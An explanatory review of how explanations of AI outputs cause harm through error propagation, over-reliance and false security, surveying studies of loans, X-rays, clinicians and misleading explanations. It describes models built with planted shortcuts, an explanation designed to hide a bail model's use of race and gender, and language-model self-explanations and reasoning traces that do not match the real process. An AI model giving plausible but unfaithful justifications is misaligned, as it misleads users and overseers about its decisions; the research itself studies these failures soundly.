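# How AI explanations can cause harm: error propagation, over-reliance and false security

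## What AI explanations are, and three ways they can do harm

An AI explanation is any account a person receives of why an AI system produced a particular output. For example, a loan applicant may read that her short job tenure counted against her, or a radiologist may see part of a scan shaded red beside the word "malignant". MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, and by the 1990s researchers were looking for ways to make neural networks intelligible, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. Demand for explanations has grown with the spread of "black boxes", models that predict well but whose workings nobody can follow by inspection. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to explain their outputs.

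Martens and colleagues give five reasons why people want explanations. An explanation can win acceptance for a system, justify a decision to the person it affects, expose faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, help developers improve the model, or teach people something about their business or the world. These aims can conflict. When the model is wrong, winning acceptance for it works against exposing its faulty reasoning, yet the same bar chart may be used for both purposes.

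### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a woman with a monthly income of $2,800 applies for a loan. The bank's model estimates her chance of default at 31 per cent. The bank refuses anyone above 25 per cent, so it turns her down, and she asks why.

One possible reply is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between the model's average prediction and her score among the features. If the average is 12 per cent, the 19 points above it might break down as 9 for income, 7 for job tenure and 5 for loan size, less 2 for a clean repayment record. LIME, the best-known alternative, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of her application, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and reports the formula's weights.

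A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been above $3,000. She can act on that, which is hardly possible with a column of SHAP values. Martens and colleagues use almost the same example and point out that the explanation also reveals the bank's income threshold.

Attributions and counterfactuals of this kind are post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after the model's output. The bank therefore runs both a model and an explainer, and either can go wrong. Some explainers are partly random, so two runs of approximate SHAP on the same refusal can pick out different "important" features. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP should be expected to differ even when both are accurate about the model,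 because they rest on different assumptions.

If the bank uses a language model to assess applications, the applicant can ask it to explain its answer. The model then writes a self-explanation, its own justification of the answer, for example that a recent change of employer makes her income less certain. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such text is not really an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output, but that it can still be useful as a prompt to critical thinking. It counts as an AI explanation in the broad sense because the applicant receives it as one, and receiving it that way can lead to harm.

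A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. For a loan application, it might cover the applicant's income, five months in the current job and repayment record, then conclude with a refusal. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a justification generated afterwards. But it may not have done so in a given case. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, includes cases where the reasoning is inconsistent with the final answer.

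All four replies are easy to misread in the same way. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Seven points for job tenure answers the first question. The model may be using tenure as a stand-in for something else and still predict well, but an applicant who wants to know what is wrong with her finances will probably take the seven points as the answer.

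### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability", which any loan officer would find plausible, although the model doesn't use it.

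A faithful explanation can also look absurd. For example, a model might pick up a link between defaults and the hour at which people apply, and a faithful attribution would then show a long bar next to "submitted 02:14". This may be very useful to the officer, because it gives her grounds to doubt the model. But people do not always treat strange explanations as information about the model. Bove and colleagues cite work in insurance fraud and environmental studies where experts questioned accurate predictions because the explanations clashed with their prior knowledge. They also mention the social science finding that people tend to ignore what does not fit their beliefs.

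Anyone can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires tests on the model itself, which the applicant cannot run. Bove and colleagues want developers to assess faithfulness before anything else, since this needs no users, though they concede that researchers have not settled how to define or measure it.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation guarantees less than it seems to. It can be faithful to a model that is wrong.

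### Where each harm begins

Suppose the applicant has in fact worked for the same firm for six years, but the firm changed its name in the spring and the bank's data feed treated it as a new employer. The model therefore received a job tenure of five months. The attribution faithfully shows that tenure added seven points to her risk. The officer finds short tenure a sensible reason and refuses the loan. This is error propagation, in which a faulty model's mistake reaches a human decision or belief through its output and explanation. The mistake begins in the model or in the data that feeds it. Bove and colleagues ask "I understand — but should I?" about explanations of wrong predictions that users cannot recognise as wrong.

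Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that it is a behavior, distinct from an attitude such as trust. A busy officer can distrust the model and still click "refuse" because the queue is long. The paper gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. The opposite is under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Research on automation has made this distinction since the 1990s, using the terms misuse and disuse.

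False security is unjustified confidence that a system is safe, fair or under control because it comes with explanations. It arises in the institutions around the system, such as the bank's risk committee or its regulator. Unlike the other two harms, it can occur even when every output is correct. If the committee cancels an audit because every refusal now comes with a reason, its confidence is unjustified even if the model makes no mistakes that month. Martens and colleagues speak of an "illusion of accountability". One cause is overgeneralisation. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) points out that users may stretch a local explanation, which concerns a single output, beyond its valid scope. For example, a committee that sees sensible-looking reasons for a thousand refusals may mistake them for a test of the model.

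Over-reliance can become false security over time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) introduces the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would warrant. People rely on a system more with each week of satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce that reliance. An organisation whose people over-rely on a system in this way has little reason to look for errors.

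"Over-reliance" comes from the study of automation, "error propagation" is an ordinary engineering term, and "false sense of security" appears in the title of *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). The grouping of the three doesn't seem to come from any single author, and it is best treated as a convenient way to sort cases.

This three-way division resembles a framework from Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes that evaluators look for harm at three layers: capability (the system and its components), human interaction (people's experience with the system) and systemic impact (the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment). The paper mentions over-reliance as something to study at the human interaction layer.

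The correspondence is only rough, however. The layers are places to measure risk, and Weidinger and colleagues stress that they interact, that their boundaries are gradual, and that evaluators can detect the same broad risk at any layer and in any order. For error propagation, a developer can measure at the capability layer how often the model errs and how faithful its explanations are, but whether an error reaches a decision can be observed only when a person is making one. False security is only a small part of systemic impact, since one committee's misplaced confidence can do damage long before the effects show up in society at large.

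*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, reports that when Velázquez and colleagues sorted a public database of AI incidents by the framework's layers, most incidents stemmed from human interaction. This is a reason not to look only at the model. But the database covers AI failures of every kind, so the result cannot show how many involved an explanation.

### Which repair would have prevented the damage?

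A single refusal can involve all three harms. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a better model, a better interface or an independent check would have prevented the damage.

A loan officer may see only the score and the attribution chart because the bank keeps applicants' documents in another department. She is skilled and reads the chart carefully. The record shows five months, which is a reason for caution, so she refuses the loan and passes on an error. Redrawing the chart would not have prevented this, because the data was wrong. A study that counted accepted wrong outputs would still class her decision as over-reliance, because the bare definition covers only what a user did. The test also takes into account what she could have done instead.

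In another version of the case, six years of payslips are in a folder on her desk. She would normally look through them, but the chart gives her a tidy reason and she stops there. This is over-reliance in the fuller sense, and a better interface might prevent it, for instance by asking for her own assessment before showing the score.

Suppose that the bank's analysts, rather than either officer, used to provide an independent check by re-examining a sample of refusals from scratch every quarter, and that management dropped this check once each refusal came with reasons. The renamed firm has several hundred employees, and the check would probably have revealed by summer that the bank was turning them all down for short tenure. Without it, the error continues for years.

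The test does not always give the same answer. An interface that fetched the payslips automatically would have helped the first officer too, and would have put her in the same position as the second. So the line between error propagation and over-reliance depends on what a user could have checked with reasonable effort, and the workplace partly determines that.

Real studies can be just as ambiguous. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This points to error propagation, because an unbiased model would have removed the problem at its source. But the clinicians also had their own knowledge to check the advice against, and the result does not rule out that a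 different display would have prompted them to use it. The 9.1-point drop alone also does not show what the explanations contributed, because biased advice can do harm without them.

### Other ways of sorting the harms

Harms from explanations can also be classified by intent. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) distinguish dark patterns, which designers build to deceive users, from pitfalls, which are harmful effects that nobody intended. They illustrate pitfalls with an experiment in which two groups, one with a background in AI and one without, watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its moves, and one displayed bare numbers. These numbers were Q-values, the scores the robot used to rank its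 possible actions, and they did not show why one action scored higher than another. Participants were not told what the numbers were.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. Participants with an AI background associated mathematics with intelligence and expected to be able to act on the numbers later, while the others took their inability to understand the display as a sign that the machine was intelligent. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline for comparison. Ehsan and Riedl point out that a pitfall like this can become a dark pattern if a designer creates it on purpose.

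Intent matters a great deal for blame, but any of the three harms can arise by accident or by design. For example, a company that deliberately selects flattering explanations is creating false security on purpose. The later literature on pitfalls has also focused mainly on the individual user. Anik and Bunt (2026) reviewed it in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* and arrived at two categories, effects on users and faults in the design of explanations. A misled regulator has no obvious place in either. Their own study of 32 people hints at how a regulator might be misled. Participants preferred detailed explanations of a system's training data, which also raised perceived trust and understanding. These explanations would look successful by the usual measures, but Anik and Bunt worry that the same readers may have overestimated how well they understood the system.

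Martens and colleagues take a much broader view. They list seven properties that can make an explanation bad, including unfaithfulness, instability and cherry-picking, and seven resulting dangers, each with several causes. Some of the dangers, such as privacy breaches and leaks of trade secrets, fall outside the three harms. In another of their examples, a judge sees an AI prediction that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend, with an explanation that lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features. The judge throws out a plea agreement because of that list. If the prediction was right, the explanation has caused under-reliance rather than over-reliance, because it led the judge to reject a correct prediction. Nobody knows how often any of this happens, and Martens and colleagues call for studies of how frequent and severe each cause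 and danger is.

The scheme of Bove and colleagues comes closest to the repair test. They hold that a successful explanation needs an accurate model, an explainer that is faithful and meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the result and uses it properly. They class both over-reliance and under-reliance as the user's "biased inferences". Their typology stops at the user, so it has no place for the bank's risk committee. Unlike the three harms, though, it gives the explainer its own category. Suppose that the model is right to refuse a loan, but the explainer wrongly attributes the refusal to the applicant's job tenure, and she turns down a better job to build up her tenure. No model error has propagated, but a false belief has still reached her through the explanation, as a model error would, and a better model would not have helped. It seems most natural to treat this as a variant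 of error propagation in which the explainer is the faulty part.

The repair test can be hard to apply to a live system. Bove and colleagues note that failures of the model, the explainer and the user can overlap and amplify one another, and practitioners may then be unable to tell where the trouble started. The cause is known in advance in the invented loan case, but a bank that notices only a rise in complaints has to work backwards from the refusals, using the explanations as part of its evidence.

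## How a faulty model's errors pass through its explanation

Researchers can build a fault into a model on purpose and watch what people do with its output, so they do not have to work backwards as the bank does. They usually choose a fault that the model acquires in training. Such faults can do more damage than the renamed employer in the loan case, which affected one firm's staff, because the model repeats them for everyone whose data fits the pattern.

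### From the training data to the decision

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on the tag that a hospital prints on its images. This could happen if most of the arthritis cases in the training data came from one specialist hospital. Its tag would then appear mainly on diseased knees, and a model could predict well by looking for the tag without examining the joint. A pattern like this, which holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task, is called a spurious correlation, and a model that exploits one has learned a shortcut.

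Testing can miss the shortcut because developers usually test on data from the same collection, where the images carry the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy therefore stays high throughout development and overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a program to tell Christian from atheist posts in an old collection of online discussions, where message headers and author names revealed the answer. It scored 94.0 per cent on other posts from the collection and 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score about 50. When they removed many of the misleading features and retrained it, the first score fell to 88.6 and the second rose to 69.0, so a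 developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the program that did worse on the web pages.

Suppose a man with healthy knees visits the specialist hospital about a sports injury. His X-ray carries the tag, so the model wrongly predicts arthritis. An explainer then produces a heatmap, a feature attribution that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. A radiologist looks at the X-ray, the prediction and the heatmap and writes a report, which a surgeon acts on. The model made its error before the heatmap appeared, so the heatmap can only change how the radiologist interprets the prediction.

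### When the explanation shows the fault

A faithful heatmap highlights the tag in the corner and leaves the joint dark. The radiologist then has the information she needs to catch the error, but she still has to notice the tag, realise that it has no bearing on arthritis, and trust her own reading enough to overrule the model.

A hospital tag is easy to recognize as a faulty input. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a harder case, a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die and gave a lot of weight to whether a priest had visited. Priests often visit dying patients, so a visit does predict death, and a reader could reasonably accept it as a useful input. But if visiting patterns change, the model's estimates could become wrong.

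Some of a model's faults look like ordinary facts about a person when an explanation shows them. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a loan model to be biased against women and showed its predictions to 350 people, who judged whether each applicant would repay on time. One version of the model used the applicant's gender. The other used the applicant's university, which worked as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts taken straight from the weights of a simple model, so there was little doubt that they were faithful.

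Explanations helped people recognise that the model was unfair when the chart had a bar labelled "gender", but made no significant difference to how fair they thought it was when the bar was labelled "university". But in both versions, people who saw explanations approved significantly fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Even those who had noticed the bias tended to go along with it. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions.

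### When the explanation hides the fault

An unfaithful heatmap might highlight the joint even though the model had relied on the tag. The radiologist would then see a sensible reason for a wrong answer, and nothing on the screen would prompt her to doubt it.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that many post-hoc explainers are inherently somewhat unfaithful because they build a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, and it would no longer be a black box. So the two models must differ somewhere, and the user can't know whether they differ on the point that matters.

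*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case from an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani. They built a model that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race and gender, and paired it with an explanation that cited acceptable ones, such as earlier time in jail. Among 41 participants, those who saw the misleading explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model alone, although its decisions were the same. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanation to mislead, but an explanation method could produce a milder version of the same error by accident. If race and past jail terms are correlated in the data, a simple formula fitted to the model's outputs can attribute its decisions to either one.

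A faithful explanation can also fail to reveal a fault if the case being explained doesn't trigger it. On an X-ray without a tag, the knee model may rely on the joint, and its heatmap will look normal. An engineer who inspects only such images has no reason to suspect that the model relies on tags when they are present.

A heatmap can highlight a tag that the model ignored. Adebayo and colleagues ran four attribution methods on sound models that ignored the tag, using images that contained one. They compared the heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a model that relied only on the tag, using a similarity scale on which unrelated images score close to zero. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so even a careful reader could reject a sound model on that evidence.

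### Counting the errors that get through

How many wrong decisions result depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what people do when it is wrong and when it is right. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *w* be the human error rate in those cases, and *r* the human error rate in the cases where the AI is right. Then:

final error rate = *e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

People working alone have a *w* and an *r* too, because they decide the same cases. The rise in *w* when they get the AI's output measures how many of its errors it passes on to them. (If there are more than two possible answers, *w* is not quite the same as over-reliance, since someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.)

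Here are some invented figures for 100 cases, 20 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | Wrong decisions in the 20 cases the AI gets wrong | Wrong decisions in the 80 cases it gets right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| People with AI | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| People with AI and an explanation that exposes faults | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| People with AI and an explanation that only persuades | 16 | 1 | 17 |

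For people with AI, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. The AI has helped overall, but people accepted six of its errors that they would have avoided on their own. The last two rows both come to 17, but with the persuasive explanation people accept more of the AI's mistakes and reject less of its good advice. A study that reported only overall accuracy would not show this difference.

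This happens because, with *e* at 0.2, a one-percentage-point change in *r* carries as much weight as a four-point change in *w*. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI will therefore often look good if the AI is usually right.

That condition can fail after deployment. If the model is moved to a hospital where its shortcut no longer works and *e* doubles to 0.4, with *w* and *r* unchanged, people given the persuasive explanation would make about 33 wrong decisions in 100, compared with 28 for people alone and 24 for people given the fault-exposing explanation.

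A real experiment shows the same trade-off, though without explanations. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, and half the lists left out the correct one. When the list included the correct diagnosis, doctors who had the list were right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for those who didn't. (The paper prints 72.7, but its totals imply one more correct diagnosis.) When the list left it out, they were right 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.6 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and overall accuracy was similar, at 57.4 per cent with the list and 56.3 per cent without. If only 20 lists in 100 had left out the correct diagnosis, the same rates would have produced about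 27 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases with the list and 33 without.

The doctors without a list also did much worse on the cases the AI missed. Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for doctors too, so using one overall human error rate for *w* and *r* would be a mistake.

The formula also works only if the right answers are known. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations raised measured accuracy and lowered approvals for women. The researchers had linked gender to late repayment in constructing the data and estimated the correct answers from that data, so participants who went along with the bias scored better.

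### The clinicians and the biased model

The study of 457 clinicians, in which biased advice with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, also measured the effect of biased advice alone. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states completed a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

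Each clinician reviewed nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) as possible causes. The first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Healthcare IT News reported that, in this *JAMA* study, three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one.

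One crudely biased model described in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. For these patients, its heatmap explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than infection.

Baseline accuracy was 73 per cent. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

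| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The difference in the bottom row, which McKnight's Senior Living gives as 2.3 points after rounding, was not statistically significant. The biased predictions caused the harm. There is no sign that the explanations added to it, and they removed at most about a fifth of it. Most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out a condition the patient doesn't have, and the explanations did little to restore it.

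The result is discouraging because the researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps concentrated entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the model. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 per cent of the participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be one reason they did not. A clinician unaware of such faults may think a heatmap that highlights a rib is merely imprecise. The researchers also thought that images might explain a model's behaviour poorly and that text might work better.

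The study has limits. The participants were younger than average for their profession, and in a web survey they couldn't consult colleagues or order follow-up tests as they could on a real ward. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, hardly enough to discover a rule about age.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the AI's benefit. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one in some cases and like the standard one in the rest, the averages suggest that it would do more harm than good once the biased share passed about 20 per cent without explanations, or 33 per cent with them. The higher threshold is uncertain because the explanations' effect on the biased cases was not significant.

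### Do explanations help people find a fault?

The best-known evidence that a faulty model's errors pass through its explanation comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a model to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. As intended, the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Ten students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of the image behind each prediction. Afterward, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

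This is a large change, but the test was easy, since nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The study also had no group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, and no sound model to show whether explanations would have lowered trust in that too.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) later set a harder task, in which participants tried to learn to predict what a model would do. On a biased wolf-and-husky dataset, three attribution methods helped them significantly. On failures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, no method helped more than having no explanation. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), summarizes this line of work as showing that heatmaps can reveal biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. One of Fel's two proposed reasons is that a heatmap shows which part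 of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. That would fit the clinicians, who could see that a bone was highlighted but had to work out that the model was using it to estimate age.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can find a fault they haven't been told about. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. Participants who saw only predictions gave these a median rating of 4, a recommendation. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave 3, the middle of the scale. The explanations made participants less sure, but not enough to reject the classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, proposing a different way to score explainers on unknown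 faults and finding that some may be effective. Even if it is right, readers can miss the necessary information in an explanation.

It also matters whether people catch a model's errors because they can see them or because they have become suspicious of every answer. Labarta and colleagues showed 139 people an image, its correct label and an explanation, hid the model's answer, and asked whether the model had got it right. With SHAP, participants identified 78 per cent of the wrong answers, the most of any of the six methods, but they also doubted 66 per cent of the right ones. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, they identified only 42 per cent of the wrong answers and doubted 22 per cent of the right ones. The most useful explanation was a plain list of the model's confidence scores, with which they identified 64 per cent of the wrong answers and doubted 25 per cent of the right ones.

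If 20 in 100 answers are wrong, as in the earlier mix, SHAP users would misjudge about 58 cases, Grad-CAM users 29 and users of confidence scores 27. Someone who assumed that the AI was always right would misjudge 20. Vigilant users can therefore lose a lot of accuracy by doubting correct answers, but blind acceptance is still not a good policy because it would let all 20 errors through.

Since a static chart cannot answer questions, some researchers hope that conversation will help. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could also question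 an assistant built on a language model, while the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then worked without feedback or assistance.

Afterwards, participants had to identify the ranges of each feature where the model was most wrong. The conversational group got 34 per cent of these questions right and the other group 31 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 17 per cent. Both groups made better predictions than the model, with an average error of about 99 rentals against the model's 121.

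These preliminary results show that lay people can correct a faulty model, but not that the explanations enabled them to, because every participant had the charts. The researchers had also warned participants that the model was imperfect and given them feedback on cases chosen to include its mistakes. Even so, participants missed about two-thirds of the faulty regions. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study with a group that gets no assistance.

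### When exposing the fault works

People are better at spotting a faulty model when they know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues warned half of their participants about possible spurious signals. Warned participants who used a concept method, which measures how much a model depends on an idea the user names in advance, rejected the faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. The median was still 3 among warned participants who used heatmaps or a method that ranks influential training images, and it stayed at 4 among those who had no explanation. The concept method works only if someone has thought of the right concept to test.

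Goyal and colleagues tested a similar combination of warning and explanation in the second half of their experiment. They told participants that the model had failed a legal test for discrimination, under which the approval rate for women should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. Without explanations, this warning had no significant effect. When participants were also told which universities were associated with women, they recognised that the university-based model was unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. When explanations were added, people who saw that model recognised the unfairness and approved more women. Some of them may just have been following the 80 per cent rule they had just read, without working out which predictions were wrong. The warning also depended on someone having already measured the bias.

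People can spot a model's fault from its explanation without being warned, if the fault conflicts with ordinary knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from their two religion classifiers to online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though test accuracy favoured the other one. In a further experiment, workers marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes per person, it generalised much better. Email headers obviously have nothing to do with belief in God, but judging whether a bone should matter in a lung diagnosis takes more expertise, and knowing what a person's university indicates about their gender takes more still.

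These workers also compared several explanations at once, and did better when the researchers chose examples that covered many different features than when the examples were random. Comparing explanations helps distinguish a pattern, such as the same tag highlighted in fifty of them, from an accident. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates this comparison. Its method isolates the stretches of sound behind a classifier's decisions, has audio models describe them in words, and uses a language model to find recurring descriptions. On data with known spurious correlations, the method reliably revealed the shortcuts, such as a model that used laughter to detect applause.

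A developer can pool explanations in this way and then repair the model before a hospital or bank adopts it, but a radiologist seeing one patient can do neither. Jabbour likewise advises researchers to look for biased behaviour before deployment, through careful validation.

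## When the explanation itself is wrong and people learn from it

A sound model can still come with a bad explanation. Suppose the hospital replaces its faulty knee model with one that bases its diagnoses on the joint and gets every one right, but the new explainer keeps highlighting a harmless ridge of bone. A trainee radiologist who studies fifty of these correct diagnoses, each with the ridge highlighted, may conclude that the ridge is a sign of arthritis.

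Comparing a model's answers with the truth can reveal errors in its predictions, but not an error that is only in its explanation. While the trainee has the model, checking her reports against the truth won't reveal her false belief about ridges either, because she can copy the model's answers. The false belief causes harm later, when she reads X-rays alone or teaches a colleague what to look for.

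In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues call this the misinformation effect of explanations. The term comes from psychology, where Loftus and others showed in the 1970s that wrong information received after an event can change people's memory of it. Later studies found that these distortions can persist after a correction.

### Right labels, wrong reasons

Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. The researchers then split them into four groups of 40 for twelve more buildings. One group had no help, one saw an AI's answer, and two saw the answer with an explanation of up to three sentences. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers made sure its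 answers were always right.

For one of the two explanation groups, the researchers prompted the model to give reasons that didn't fit the answer. The reasons mentioned things visible in the photograph but described another style. For example, a correct answer of "Art Nouveau" might come with a remark about strict symmetry, a Georgian trait. Participants could reopen the original descriptions at any time to check. Finally, everyone classified six more buildings without the AI and described each style in their own words.

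| Per cent | Alone, before | Main task | Alone, after | Describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| AI answer only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| AI answer, right reasons | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| AI answer, wrong reasons | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

(The first column follows from the gains that Spitzer and colleagues report. Guessing would give 33 in the first three columns.)

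The AI was always correct, so people in the AI groups made mistakes in the main task only by rejecting its answers. People shown incorrect explanations rejected 14 per cent of the answers, significantly more than the 7.5 per cent rejected by people shown correct explanations. But people shown no explanations rejected 12 per cent, which is not significantly different from 14 per cent.

The abstract also reports that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the figures give this little support. The group given correct explanations finished about nine points ahead of the group given wrong ones, though it had started nearly seven points ahead. The groups gained 13.7 and 11.2 points respectively, a difference of about a seventh of one building per person on a test of six buildings. Spitzer and colleagues state that their data do not support the hypothesis.

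The last column shows the clearest sign of harm. People who had read wrong reasons described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers. They also scored lower than the other two groups, but not significantly. A language model did the grading, though its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. Perhaps people who saw only the answers had to work out the reasons themselves from the descriptions they had read, while the wrong reasons competed with those descriptions.

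Nearly every ordinary check would have missed this damage. The AI was 100 per cent accurate, and people working with it scored 86 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for people without it. Even after the AI was taken away, people who had read wrong reasons scored 12 points higher than people who had never used it, probably because twelve correctly labelled photographs are good practice whatever the text beside them. The damage appeared only when the researchers asked people to describe the styles. Spitzer and colleagues compare their participants to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The knee model that relied on a hospital tag had the same fault.

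### When wrong reasons discredit a right answer

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong explanation, those that don't fit the AI's answer and those that fit it but are irrelevant to the case. The architecture explanations were of the first kind. In 2024 Cabitza and colleagues tested the second kind.

Researchers gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with help from what looked like ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the students had to find the word that didn't belong with the others. The system correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Of the 19 answers, 13 were right, and 6 of those came with a misleading explanation. The researchers put nine right answers at the start so that the students would come to trust the system.

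The students did significantly worse on puzzles where a right answer came with a misleading explanation than where it came with a good one. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79 per cent of the time. The drop was largest among the weakest students. Students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets of puzzles.

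Cabitza and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a bad explanation makes people wary of good advice. This is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading. The students may instead have accepted the reason, applied it to the puzzle and arrived at a different option. The study can't show which happened, and it was small, with different puzzles in each set. However, the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger than measured.

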